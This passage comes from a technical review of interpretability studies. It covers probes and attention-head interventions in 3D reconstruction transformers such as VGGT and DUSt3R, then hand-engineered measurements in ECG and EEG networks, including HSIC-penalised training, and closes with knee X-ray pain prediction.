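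| Fundamental matrix | Implied | Implied |
| Patches that an attention head connects | Not trained | Not trained |

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, chose the fundamental matrix F as their main target because nobody had trained the networks to predict it. This precaution is weaker than it seems, because VGGT's camera tokens must contain the camera parameters by the last layer, and F follows from those by the formula above. A small non-linear probe should therefore find F there. It is more informative to ask where F first becomes readable and how the network computes it. Some of the training labels for both networks also came from classical reconstruction software, which is a mild form of label leakage.

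Networks trained without 3D labels avoid the problem. *Cross-View Completion Models are Zero-shot Correspondence Estimators* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained to fill in the hidden parts of one view using another view. The networks' cross-attention already picked out matching points precisely. DUSt3R starts from the weights of such a network, so some of its matching ability probably predates its 3D training. *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation* (Nordström, Loiseau and colleagues, 2026) trained a network from scratch on multiple views without 3D labels. A small adapter could read camera motion from this network more accurately than from earlier self-supervised networks.

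### Where the fundamental matrix becomes readable

Bratulić and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on every layer of VGGT and Depth Anything 3, a similar network, and on every decoder block of DUSt3R. The probes output F and learned by reducing the Sampson error over known matches:

d = (x′ᵀFx)² / [(Fx)₁² + (Fx)₂² + (Fᵀx′)₁² + (Fᵀx′)₂²]

The square root of d is roughly the total distance the two points would have to move to satisfy the constraint. For the false match at height 0.40, it is about 0.11. Unlike r², this error can be interpreted on its own, because a well-calibrated classical system typically keeps it below one or two pixels.

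In VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the probe's error dropped suddenly around layers 12 to 14 and kept falling until the last layer. In DUSt3R, it was already low in the early decoder blocks. Linear probes and probes trained for a single round had larger errors but showed the same pattern, which suggests that the networks, rather than the probe, did most of the computation. Bratulić and colleagues also point out that the predicted matrices were close to rank 2, the rank of a true fundamental matrix, although training didn't enforce this. Any accurate estimate of the fundamental matrix would be close to rank 2, so this adds little evidence beyond the low error.

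VGGT's design provides something like a raw-input control because its camera tokens start with the same learned values whatever the photographs show. A probe on these initial tokens could do no better than guess a typical fundamental matrix F, so any information about the particular photographs must reach the tokens through attention. But the patch tokens may already have held that information several layers earlier. Probing an untrained network would show how much of it random attention can carry.

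All the objects in DTU, one of the datasets, were photographed from the same 49 positions, so the same matrices recur across objects and a probe could succeed just by recognising the positions. Results on the synthetic dataset are better evidence because its cameras were placed randomly.

*RegimeVGGT* (You, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) probed VGGT's patches for depth, surface direction and 3D position, and subtracted the r² of a control probe given only the patch's location, colour and edge strength. Most of the gain came in layers 11 to 18, close to where Bratulić and colleagues found F. The control is rather weak. VGGT receives its patches from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and DINOv2's activations would have been a harder baseline because they could predict much of the depth in a single photograph. The study also split the data by patch, so one photograph could supply both training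 and test examples, much like the games in the AlphaZero study. It also recorded scores on held-out scenes.

### Attention heads that match points

An attention head gives each patch weights that determine how much information it takes from every other patch. Bratulić and colleagues checked whether a patch's largest weight in the other photograph fell on its true match. In VGGT, many heads matched patches well between layers 10 and 16, starting just before F became readable. Earlier layers instead connected parts of the same kind, such as one chair leg with a different chair leg.

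*Understanding Multi-View Transformers* (Stary, Gaubil et al., 2025) found a similar progression in DUSt3R. Five of the twelve cross-attention heads in the first decoder block performed matching. The share of correct matches from the best head in each block rose from 40% to over 60% in six blocks, with 196 patches to choose from. The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the pointmap after every layer. Cross-attention pulled the patches visible in both photographs towards their matches, which distorted the second view's shape. Self-attention then moved the remaining patches to restore it. So DUSt3R seems to revise matches and shape together, whereas the classical pipeline mostly settles the matches first.

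Appearance is an obvious confounder, because matching patches usually look alike. *SAF3R* (2026) compares the ten patches that one VGGT matching head favours with the ten most similar according to DINO, and the two lists overlap heavily. The change from any chair leg to the correct one is evidence that later heads do more than compare appearance. Scenes full of identical objects test this better, but the results are mixed. Bratulić and colleagues arranged identical symmetric objects in a circle. VGGT could handle the scene when uneven lighting cast shadows that distinguished the objects, while classical methods failed. Under symmetric lighting every method failed, as expected, because nothing in the photographs distinguished the objects. *MVDG* (2026) shows that repeated structures in real scenes can also mislead VGGT.

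### Switching off the matches

To test whether the networks use these matches, Bratulić and colleagues set the attention weights of the best matching heads to zero and calculated F from the cameras the network then predicted. In VGGT, disabling four heads in one middle layer substantially damaged the result, and larger interventions made it useless. Doing the same in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect. Removing only the weight on the exact matching patch did less harm, probably because the neighbouring patches still gave the match's approximate location.

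This is good evidence that VGGT's camera estimates depend on these heads, but weaker evidence that the estimates depend on the matching, because the heads may do other things too, as the researchers acknowledge. Disabling the same number of non-matching heads in the same middle layers would be a fairer comparison than disabling heads in early or late layers. In DUSt3R, the broadest interventions left 72% of cases without a valid camera, so the errors reported for them describe only the other 28%.

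You et al. disturbed one global attention layer at a time by shuffling its keys, the vectors that attention uses to find patches. This changed the predicted cameras most near layer 15 and the predicted depths most near layer 14. Shuffling a single layer between 19 and 24 had little effect, but skipping global attention in all six made the camera poses collapse on long image sequences, although the 3D shape survived. A network can compensate for damage to one layer, so testing layers one at a time can miss a computation that several layers share.

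DUSt3R has no camera token, and Stary and colleagues asked whether it still computes one pose and applies it to the whole scene, as classical software does. They suspected that a few patches that receive attention from everywhere might store the pose, so they disabled those patches in one transformer block. The pointmap hardly changed. They conclude that DUSt3R is unlikely to use a global pose, but they tested only one pair of photographs and one place where the pose might be stored. The fundamental matrix F can still be decoded from DUSt3R, but any correct pointmap implies F, so this doesn't show that the network uses a global pose.

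Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) give a clearer case of largely unused information in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*. They mixed unrelated photographs into VGGT's input. By the last layer, both attention and activations separated these photographs from the relevant ones, although VGGT had not been explicitly trained to do this. The unrelated photographs still degraded the reconstruction. Removing them with a simple threshold on the last layer and running VGGT again improved the results.

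### What an exact vocabulary doesn't settle

Construct validity is a much smaller problem for the fundamental matrix (F) than for a king-safety score, because F is clearly a good measure of epipolar geometry. The formula still assumes a static scene and pinhole cameras, in which light travels straight through a single point. A fisheye lens bends the epipolar lines into curves, and VGGT does not support fisheye or panoramic images. On real photographs, the "true" F may itself be a COLMAP estimate that contains errors.

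The larger uncertainty is whether the network gets the right geometry from matched points or from learned expectations about how scenes usually look. Wang and colleagues show VGGT recovering a scene from two photographs that don't overlap. Since these photographs have no points to match, the network must rely at least partly on learned expectations.

In tests of VGGT, Bratulić and colleagues covered patches in one of two photographs taken from similar angles. About half of the attention heads that had matched a covered patch still pointed to the right place. The Sampson error barely rose for VGGT, but it rose clearly for SIFT and for a learned matcher. The researchers describe this as hallucinating the missing matches. VGGT could also be using plain geometry, since a hidden patch's position is easy to work out when the surrounding patches have all shifted the same way.

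Changes in lighting and colour hardly affected VGGT when they applied to both photographs. When only one photograph had overhead or neon lighting, errors above 10 pixels became more common. The epipolar constraint does not depend on lighting, so these failures show that VGGT's matching depends on appearance, as in classical software. VGGT also remained stable across focal lengths from 24 to 100 mm. When the two cameras were close together, the classical methods were more accurate than VGGT when they worked.

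These networks differ most from classical software when no valid reconstruction exists. *Can These Views Be One Scene?* (Paul, Kaushik and Yuille, 2026) tested several networks on random noise, repeated copies of one image and mixtures of unrelated scenes. DUSt3R, VGGT and two others still produced dense 3D shapes. In the random mixtures, about 89% of image pairs came from different scenes, but DUSt3R predicted no overlap for only 26% of all pairs, so it predicted false overlap for at least 70% of the unrelated ones. COLMAP, a classical system, rejects the matches or fails to place the cameras, so users can see that the reconstruction failed.

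These results show that the networks can produce a reconstruction without geometric evidence, but not that they fail to use such evidence when it exists, particularly as DUSt3R's training data contained only image pairs that belonged together. Genuine photographs can also lead to errors. *When Wider Views Fail* (2026) reports that VGGT produces inconsistent shapes when the cameras are spread widely around an object, and that its successor, VGGT-Ω, is more robust. The findings about VGGT's layers may not apply to VGGT-Ω.

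A stronger test would use a scene where the matches between photographs conflict with what the network has learned to expect. An Ames room looks rectangular from one spot but has a slanted back wall, and photographs from several other positions contain enough matches to reveal the slant. If VGGT reconstructed the slanted wall, but reverted to a rectangular room when researchers disabled its matching heads, that would show that it uses matches to override a learned expectation.

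## Electrocardiogram networks and the measurements of older ECG software

Most measurements in ECG software have simple definitions, such as the time between two points on a trace. Those points can be hard to find because waves can be faint, overlap or fade out gradually. Cardiologists have nevertheless relied on these measurements for decades. Researchers now use them to study networks that estimate a patient's age or sex from an ECG, which cardiologists cannot do by eye.

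### What the older software measures

A heartbeat starts when the heart's upper chambers activate, which appears on the ECG as a small bump called the P wave. The QRS complex follows as the lower chambers activate. Its tall peak is the R wave, and the Q and S waves are the dips before and after it. The T wave appears as the lower chambers recover. A standard ECG has 12 leads, which show the same electrical activity from different directions, so a wave that is tall in one lead may be flat or upside down in another.

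MUSE, a commercial ECG system, finds each QRS complex, cuts out a window around it, lines up the windows and averages them into one representative beat. It then locates the start and end of each wave and measures the wave's height, width, area and slope.

| Measurement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| RR interval | Time from one R wave to the next, which gives the heart rate |
| PR interval | Time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex |
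| QRS duration | How long the lower chambers take to activate |
| QT interval | Time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave |
| Amplitudes | Heights of the P, Q, R, S and T waves |
| Areas | Area between each wave and the baseline |

The software calculates intervals such as QT from all 12 leads together, and most other measurements for each lead separately. Averaging the beats reduces noise but also discards most beat-to-beat variation.

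### Predicting what the age and sex networks will say

*Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features* (Attia, Lerman and Friedman, 2021) used 245 MUSE measurements to study two Mayo Clinic networks. One estimates a patient's age, and the other gives the probability that the patient is male. Both were trained on patients' recorded age and sex, so label leakage from MUSE is not a concern. Their convolutional layers turn ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG into 640 activations, and a few more layers turn these into the age estimate or the probability.

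The researchers took 100,000 ECGs that the networks had not trained on, fitted surrogate models to the networks' outputs on half, and tested the surrogates on the other half. The linear surrogate is a weighted sum of the 245 measurements, and the non-linear one is a small neural network with two hidden layers.

| Network | Linear surrogate, r² | Non-linear surrogate, r² |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.571 | 0.702 |
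| Sex | 0.494 | 0.685 |

Attia and colleagues interpret the improvement from the non-linear surrogate as evidence that the networks use the measurements non-linearly. For sex, part of the improvement may instead come from the network's last step, which non-linearly converts its score into a probability between 0 and 1. A weighted sum fits this probability poorly even if the score itself is a weighted sum. Fitting the surrogate to the score instead would avoid this problem.

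The r² of 0.702 for age also needs a baseline, because the measurements and the network's output both track the patient's real age and would agree somewhat for that reason alone. *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) reports an r² of 0.60 for predicting real age from hand-engineered ECG features, and cites 0.70 for the Mayo Clinic's age network. If the features and the network's output were related only through real age, the features would predict the output with an r² of about 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42. The comparison is rough, since the patients and features differ, but 0.702 is far above 0.42. The measurements therefore seem to predict many of the network's mistakes too, such as which 50-year-olds it will estimate to be 60.

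### Canonical correlation

A surrogate compares the measurements only with the network's final answer. To compare them with the 640 activations, Attia and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis. It looks for a weighted sum of the activations and a weighted sum of the measurements that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = highest possible correlation between a · h(x) and b · z(x)

Here h(x) is the list of activations, z(x) is the list of measurements, and a and b are lists of weights. The method then finds the next most strongly correlated pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the sums already found, and repeats this step to find up to 245 pairs in total.

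In the age network, 13 pairs had correlations of at least 0.85, and eight of these reached 0.9. In the sex network, 15 pairs reached 0.85 and ten of these reached 0.9. A correlation of 0.85 means that a linear probe could predict the pair's combination of measurements with an r² of 0.72. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because unrelated random data with this many variables and 50,000 ECGs would give a highest correlation of only about 0.18.

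Many of the measurements are nearly redundant, so 13 pairs out of 245 is not as few as it may seem. The researchers point out that 14 principal components (uncorrelated weighted sums chosen to capture as much variance as possible) account for 90% of the measurements' variance. The closeness of 13 to 14 doesn't show that the network contains nearly all of the information in the list, because canonical correlation ignores how much variance a combination accounts for. Suppose a list has two uncorrelated measurements, with variances of 99 and 1, and a network contains only the second. The first canonical correlation is a perfect 1, although the network has captured only 1% of the variance. To find out how much of the list the network contains, the researchers could have predicted each of the 14 components from the activations and reported the r² for each.

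### Heart rate in a network that estimates age

Attia and colleagues trained linear probes for individual measurements. The table shows a selection of the results. When MUSE takes a measurement in every lead, the score is for the lead with the highest r².

| Measurement | Age network, r² | Sex network, r² |
|---|---|---|
| Average RR interval | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Maximum R amplitude | 0.824 | 0.862 |
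| T-wave peak amplitude | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| QRS duration | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| QT interval corrected for heart rate | 0.548 | 0.581 |
| PR interval | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| T-wave duration | 0.248 | 0.255 |

The probes generally predicted the heights of waves better than their durations. The networks may not need precise durations, or the software may measure them badly, especially when the end of the T wave is unclear. If half of the variance in MUSE's T-wave durations were random error, even a probe that recovered the true durations exactly could score at most 0.5.

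The researchers also checked whether the probes were just detecting age or sex. Maximum R amplitude was the measurement most closely related to both, and its r² with age was only 0.13. A network that contained only an estimate of age therefore could not have produced scores like those at the top of the table.

The RR interval, which gives heart rate, had the highest score of any measurement in the age network, 0.835, yet its r² with patients' actual age was 0.0009. Heart rate alone is useless for estimating age, but a linear probe can still recover it from the network. Attia and colleagues suggest that some features come naturally with ECGs, whatever the network has to predict. They also write that both networks seem to "utilize" the same measurements, but the probes provide no evidence that either network uses them.

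The lack of correlation between heart rate and age doesn't show that the network ignores heart rate either. Correcting the QT interval requires the heart rate, so the network may need it if the corrected interval helps to estimate age. A researcher could test this by lengthening or shortening the flat stretches between beats, leaving the beats unchanged, and checking whether the age estimate changes. If it changes as QT correction predicts, the network uses heart rate to correct the interval.

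### What an untrained network would add

The main text of the study has no untrained-network control. This matters for measurements such as heart rate, which random filters can make readable to a linear probe without any training. The probe can hardly read heart rate from the raw voltages, because the beats fall at different times in each recording. But many random filters respond to a steep slope, and therefore to every QRS complex. If a later layer averages these responses over the recording, ten seconds with 12 beats will give about 1.5 times the response of ten seconds with eight.

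The same applies to the finding that the two networks have similar scores for the same measurements. The networks learned different tasks but share an architecture, which alone could make some measurements easier to read than others. If an untrained copy scored 0.80 for the RR interval, training would have added very little to the age network's 0.835, but if the copy scored 0.20, training would have made heart rate readable.

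Later work suggests that the control could make a large difference. Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared five pretrained ECG networks with a convolutional network left at its random starting weights. With a linear classifier on top, the random network matched the pretrained ones on many tasks. Most of these tasks were diagnoses rather than measurements, so the result doesn't show how well the QT interval could be predicted from a random network. Still, it makes high probe scores hard to interpret without this control, and Berger and colleagues recommend a random network as a standard baseline.

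### The part that the measurements do not explain

The best surrogates leave about 30% of the variance in each network's output unexplained. Attia and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The networks may have found features that the standard list lacks, including the overall impressions that experienced doctors form but struggle to put into words. The standard measurements may be too loosely defined or too inaccurate. Or the networks may have learned associations that happened to hold in the training data but don't hold in general.

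Experiments by Zvuloni and colleagues help to weigh these explanations. Using up to 2.3 million ECGs from a telehealth network in Brazil, they compared a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on hand-engineered features, a neural network on the raw ECG, and a neural network given both.

| Task and measure | Features | Network | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six rhythm and conduction disorders, mean area under the precision-recall curve | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
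| Predicting future atrial fibrillation, area under the ROC curve | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Estimating age, r² | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The neural network estimated the age of new patients much better than the features did, so false associations that fail on new patients cannot explain everything the features miss. Other false associations could still explain some of it, because an oddity in this telehealth network's recordings would also help with test patients from the same telehealth network. The features included measures of variation between beats, which suggests that averaging the beats together is not the only cause of the gap for age.

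Separating new features from inaccurately measured old ones is harder. A network that measured the familiar waves more precisely than the software would also estimate age better. Cardiologists could correct the wave boundaries on a few thousand ECGs and refit the surrogate to the corrected measurements. If r² rose substantially, the old features were adequate and the software had measured them badly. To check for false associations, researchers could subtract the surrogate's prediction from the network's output and test whether the remainder still predicts real age at another hospital.

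Adding the features to the network hardly changed its age estimates, and Zvuloni and colleagues conclude that the features were redundant with what it had learned. That is a reasonable conclusion about what the features add to this task, but it doesn't imply that each feature exists somewhere in the network. For diagnosis, which doctors had designed the features for, a model trained on the features did as well as the network and reached its best performance with about 100,000 recordings, compared with about 500,000 for the network. But small differences in diagnostic performance mean little, because the test set had only 827 recordings, 11 of which showed atrial fibrillation alone.

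### Training a network to avoid known features

In *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*, Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose activations had to be statistically independent of chosen hand-engineered features, then measured how well the networks could still do the task using those activations.

Their first task was to detect atrial fibrillation, a condition in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of beating. Older programs look for two signs of it, missing P waves and irregular intervals between R waves (RR intervals). The researchers used eight features of the RR intervals, such as their standard deviation, and seven features of the voltage just before each R wave, where the P wave should be.

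The penalty for dependence uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of recordings i and j in a batch of n, it computes how similar their features f are:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖² / σ²)

This is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. A second table, L, does the same for the network's 512 activations, g. After subtracting the row and column averages from both tables, which gives K̃ and L̃, the criterion is

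HSIC = Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n − 1)²

If recordings with similar RR intervals also have similar activations, the large entries of the two tables coincide and the sum is large. If the features and activations are unrelated, the products mostly cancel. Ordinary correlation misses some relationships. For example, when f is spread evenly around zero and g = f², their correlation is zero even though f determines g completely. With this choice of similarity and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the features and activations are independent.

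Training minimises the usual classification loss plus λ × HSIC, with λ set to 500 for the ECG task. Beer and colleagues also fed the hand-engineered features directly into the final layer, so the network could use them without copying them into its own activations.

To check the result, they trained one small network to predict the features from the activations and another to predict the diagnosis from the activations alone.

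| Features to avoid | Accuracy of those features alone | r² for predicting them from the activations | Accuracy of the activations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 0.51 for RR, 0.10 for P wave | 94% |
| RR intervals | 93.9% | 0.018 | 57% |
| P wave | 87.3% | −0.082 | 58% |
| Both | 95.5% | −0.007 | 52% |

The classes were balanced, so guessing would score 50%, and 52% was not significantly better. Beer and colleagues conclude that networks for atrial fibrillation learn the known features and apparently little else.

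### How much of the fall was unavoidable

The fall to 52% is weaker evidence than it looks that the network had no other information to use. The feature nearly determines the diagnosis, so requiring independence from it also removes most information about the diagnosis.

Information theory gives one limit. Write Y for the diagnosis. If g is independent of f, then

I(Y; g) ≤ H(Y | f)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the diagnosis that remains once the features are known. For a balanced diagnosis that the features predict with 95.5% accuracy, at most about 0.26 of the original 1 bit remains. With 0.26 bits of information, no prediction can be more than about 79% accurate. By this argument, the penalty would have forced the network's accuracy down from 94% to at most 79%, and the further fall below 79% would be informative.

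A direct count gives a much lower limit. If the features' classifier labels half of the recordings as fibrillation, 95.5% of that half really are fibrillation, compared with 4.5% of the other half. A prediction that is independent of the features must label the same share of each half as fibrillation. If that share is 50%, the prediction can be right about at most 54.5% of the first half, with 50% correctly labelled as fibrillation and 4.5% correctly labelled as not. The second half works the same way in reverse, so the overall limit is 54.5%, and no other share raises it. If the classifier's errors were lopsided, so that it labelled slightly more or less than half of the recordings as fibrillation, the limit could be higher, but no more than 59%.

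Nearly all of the fall to 52% was therefore unavoidable. A network that used a new, accurate sign of atrial fibrillation would have lost it too, because any accurate sign of the condition is also correlated with irregular RR intervals. The same reasoning explains the falls for the separate feature sets. Beer and colleagues attribute those falls to the correlation between the RR and P-wave features, but even without that correlation the ceilings are about 56% for RR and 63% for the P wave. Small samples, lopsided errors or incomplete independence could explain why the observed 57% for RR is slightly above its ceiling.

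Other results in the study support the researchers' conclusion better. The hand-engineered features alone reached 95.5%, while the ordinary network reached 89.8% on the main task. Adding the independent activations to the full set of features gave 92.1%, no improvement on the features alone. This agrees with the near-equal diagnosis scores that Zvuloni and colleagues found with far more data. It suggests that the network had little to add to the features, though its training data was also limited, with only 771 recordings of atrial fibrillation before balancing.

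The evidence for rediscovery is stronger for the RR features than for the P-wave features. The ordinary network's activations predicted the RR features with an average r² of 0.51, but the P-wave features with only 0.10. For the P wave, the evidence comes mostly from class activation maps, which multiply the activations at each moment by the final layer's weights to show which parts of the trace favour a diagnosis. The peak in these maps moved towards the place where a P wave would be when the network had to avoid the RR features, and towards the R wave when it had to avoid the P-wave features. The maps show which parts of the trace the network uses, but not what it measures there. The significance tests also treated thousands of beats as independent, although many came from the same recording.

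### Sleep stages and brain waves

The task in the second experiment was to distinguish rapid eye movement (REM) sleep from other sleep using an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The features to avoid were the relative strengths of four frequency bands, from slow delta waves to fast beta waves.

| Network | r² for predicting the frequency features | Accuracy of the activations alone |
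|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 90.5% |
| Trained to avoid frequency features | −0.037 | 90.3% |

The frequency features alone gave 69.5% on a balanced set. They leave up to 0.89 bits of uncertainty, far more than the features for atrial fibrillation, so a network can do well without them. The result is good evidence that the EEG contains useful signs of REM sleep besides the overall strength of each band.

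The test that gave 90.3% appears to have used the natural mix of sleep stages. About 80% of the recordings are not REM, so always answering "not REM" would score about 80%, only about 10 points below the 90.3%.

With the natural mix of sleep, requiring a prediction to be independent of the frequency classifier's label also limits its accuracy. If the classifier is 69.5% accurate for both kinds of sleep, it would label 38% of the recordings as REM. Of these, 37% would be REM, compared with 10% of the rest. An independent prediction has to label the same share of both groups as REM. The best share is 10%, which still misses REM in about 27% of the first group, or 10% of all recordings. Accuracy is therefore limited to about 90%, or roughly two percentage points higher or lower if the classifier is better at one kind of sleep than the other.

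The penalised network is therefore at the limit of what independence permits. A network would be unlikely to reach that limit, because almost all its mistakes would have to fall on the recordings where independence requires them. More plausibly, the penalty left some dependence on frequency and the check missed it. An r² near zero shows only that one small network failed to predict the features' values, and a negative r² means that it did worse than guessing their average. A useful second check would be to fit a simple linear probe, or to measure whether the frequency features differ between recordings that the network classifies as REM and those it does not.

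Beer and colleagues had suspected that traces of eye movements in the EEG might help to identify REM sleep. They located eye movements using a separate recording from electrodes near the eyes, which the network never received. Around these movements, the ordinary network's activation maps were too noisy to interpret, but the penalised network's maps had a distinct peak. Activation around slow waves, which are closely tied to frequency, became noisy under the penalty, while activation around sleep spindles, short bursts of activity, remained. The penalty seems to have worked well for directing attention to a suspected feature, even if independence was incomplete.

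The penalty applied only to the activations just before the final layer, so earlier layers may have kept the frequency features. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) trains a linear probe for each hand-crafted EEG feature on every layer, chooses the best layer on validation data and reports its score on separate test data. The same method could detect any frequency features that remain in the earlier layers.

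### Probing large ECG models

Recent work has moved from single-task networks to foundation models, which are trained on large collections of recordings and then used as a starting point for many tasks. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) describes linear probing as the leading way to compare such models when their architectures differ, because a fair comparison by fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. Some ECG networks were trained on diagnoses from rule-based software, so it is less surprising to find that software's measurements in them.

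In *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025) tested eight models on 1,650 targets, including classical ECG features. ECG-CPC, one of the smallest at 3.8 million parameters, led in five of seven task categories. It consistently did worse with a linear output layer than with one that could learn which moments of the recording to attend to. A low linear probe score for such a model may therefore mean that the probe combined the moments badly.

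The researchers also compared the activations of pairs of models using centred kernel alignment, which is the HSIC from Beer and colleagues' penalty rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Models with similar scores organised their activations very differently, so two models can be equally good at a task without having the same internal features.

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) is the most detailed search for classical measurements so far, covering 49 of them in six foundation models. The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Besides linear probes, Duan and Qiu used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating its computation. The table gives the average absolute correlation with the measurements across five depths.

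| Model | Linear probe on all activations | Best single activation | Best sparse unit | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.764 | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.651 | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.766 | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.726 | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.665 | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
| ST-MEM | 0.725 | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

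A correlation of 0.766 corresponds to an r² of about 0.59, so the linear probes did reasonably well. No single unit had a correlation close to this, so the models spread most measurements over many activations. Heart rate, QRS duration and the presence of a P wave were among the easiest to find in a single sparse unit of ECG-JEPA.

Duan and Qiu emphasise that the sparse units beat random directions in every model. But the sparse units did worse than the best original activations in every model, although there were eight times as many sparse units to choose from. For these measurements, the sparse autoencoders did not make the models easier to interpret one unit at a time. The random directions control for having thousands of candidates to choose from, but they are directions in the activations of trained models, so they cannot replace an untrained network as a control.

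*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for one of the same models, CSFM. For abnormal QRS, PR and corrected QT intervals, the best sparse units in the last layer distinguished normal from abnormal recordings with an average score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.83 for the best original activations. *CADENCE* detected abnormal values, whereas the other study predicted exact ones. *CADENCE* also uses each sparse unit's highest response anywhere in the recording, which suits abnormalities that appear in only a few beats, and has 8,192 sparse units to choose from, compared with 768 original activations.

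The QT interval contains the QRS complex, so a wide QRS lengthens the QT interval. Consistent with this overlap, *CADENCE* found similar patterns of sparse units for a wide QRS and a prolonged corrected QT interval. A probe for the QT interval may therefore succeed partly by detecting QRS duration. Testing the probe on recordings with equal QRS durations and heart rates would show how well it detects the heart's recovery, which doctors want the QT interval to measure.

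Both studies also intervened on the models' activations. Duan and colleagues trained a linear predictor for wide QRS complexes on CSFM's last layer, found the sparse unit that contributed most to the predictor's score, and removed it. In 80 recordings with wide QRS complexes, the score fell by an average of 0.40, while removing a random unit or one for atrial fibrillation had no effect. This is a useful check on the attribution method, but a drop was nearly guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the unit for its contribution to a predictor they had trained.

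Duan and Qiu also measured the side effects of their interventions in *ECG-InterpBench*. In the five models with enough usable measurements, changing sparse units disturbed the readings of unrelated measurements less than changing the original activations did. The disturbance was still 0.69 to 1.14 times as large as the intended change, and only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements in each model passed the test for inclusion.

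Neither experiment can show that a foundation model uses the QRS duration for a task, because the outputs that changed came from predictors added afterwards. The Mayo Clinic's age network would be better to test, because it estimates age without an added predictor. Researchers could find the direction for QRS duration in its 640 activations, change the activations along that direction, and compare the resulting shift in estimated age with the shift from widening the QRS complexes in the recording.

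## Networks that predict more than the clinical grade: knee X-rays and colon cancer

Measurements from ECG software left about 30% of the variance in the Mayo Clinic networks' outputs unexplained, and nobody knows how much of it is new medical information. Studies of knee X-rays and colon cancer slides raise the same question about the clinical grade, a different kind of older measure. The colon cancer research has gone much further towards answering it.

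### Grades that doctors apply by eye

A clinical grade is a hand-made summary of an image or a patient. It resembles a hand-engineered feature, except that the rule is applied by a doctor instead of a program. Different doctors have to reach the same grade, so there are usually only a few categories, based on signs that are easy to see.

The Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957, summarises osteoarthritis of the knee as a number from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Doctors assign the grade by checking an X-ray for bone spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, and hardened bone near the joint. According to *Detection and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*, even experienced specialists struggle to tell grade 1 from grades 0 and 2.

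The grade is also a poor guide to pain. Many people with a low grade have painful knees, and many with a high grade have little pain. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. One explanation is that causes outside the knee, such as stress, make their pain worse. Another is that the grade, which Kellgren and Lawrence developed in white British populations, misses some of the disease that causes pain.

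### Training on pain instead of the grade

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. The 4,172 American patients had osteoarthritis of the knee or a high risk of it, and rated their pain on a questionnaire scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). The researchers trained the network on 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of the other 1,295.

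Because the labels came from patients, the network could learn signs that the grade leaves out. But *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that the researchers also trained it to predict 19 radiological features, so it was not entirely independent of the older measures, and finding those features in it would be unsurprising.

The network's score predicted 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Both figures are low, but Pierson and colleagues mainly wanted to explain differences between groups. They used a regression of the form

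P = a + bG + cS

where P is the severity of a patient's pain, G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and S is either the grade or the network's score. The weight b is the gap in pain that remains between patients with equal S. They did the same for income and education.

| Gap in average pain (points) | Unadjusted | Adjusted for grade | Adjusted for network's score | Share due to grade | Share due to network's score |
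|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

When the researchers divided the network's score into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, it still explained more than the grade did, so its advantage didn't come from its finer scale.

If the network's score reflects disease in the knee, the grade is a poor measure of painful disease, especially for Black patients, though it may still be a good measure of the structural damage it was designed to summarise. This matters in practice because surgeons are more likely to replace knees with high grades. Pierson and colleagues calculated that if the network's score replaced the grade, and the total number of knees classed as severely diseased stayed the same, the share of Black patients' knees with both severe pain and severe disease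 would rise from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons made their decisions.

### Knee disease or information about the patient

Slides from the National Academies summarize the argument: if an image of the knee predicts pain, the pain is in the knee. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented the study as "a definitive answer". But an X-ray may also reveal things that predict pain without causing it in the knee, such as the patient's body weight or race, or the clinic that took the image.

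Pierson and colleagues checked for several of these and found no evidence that the network relied on image artefacts, body mass index or the recruitment site. Its score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial and socioeconomic group, so the network cannot be detecting race alone.

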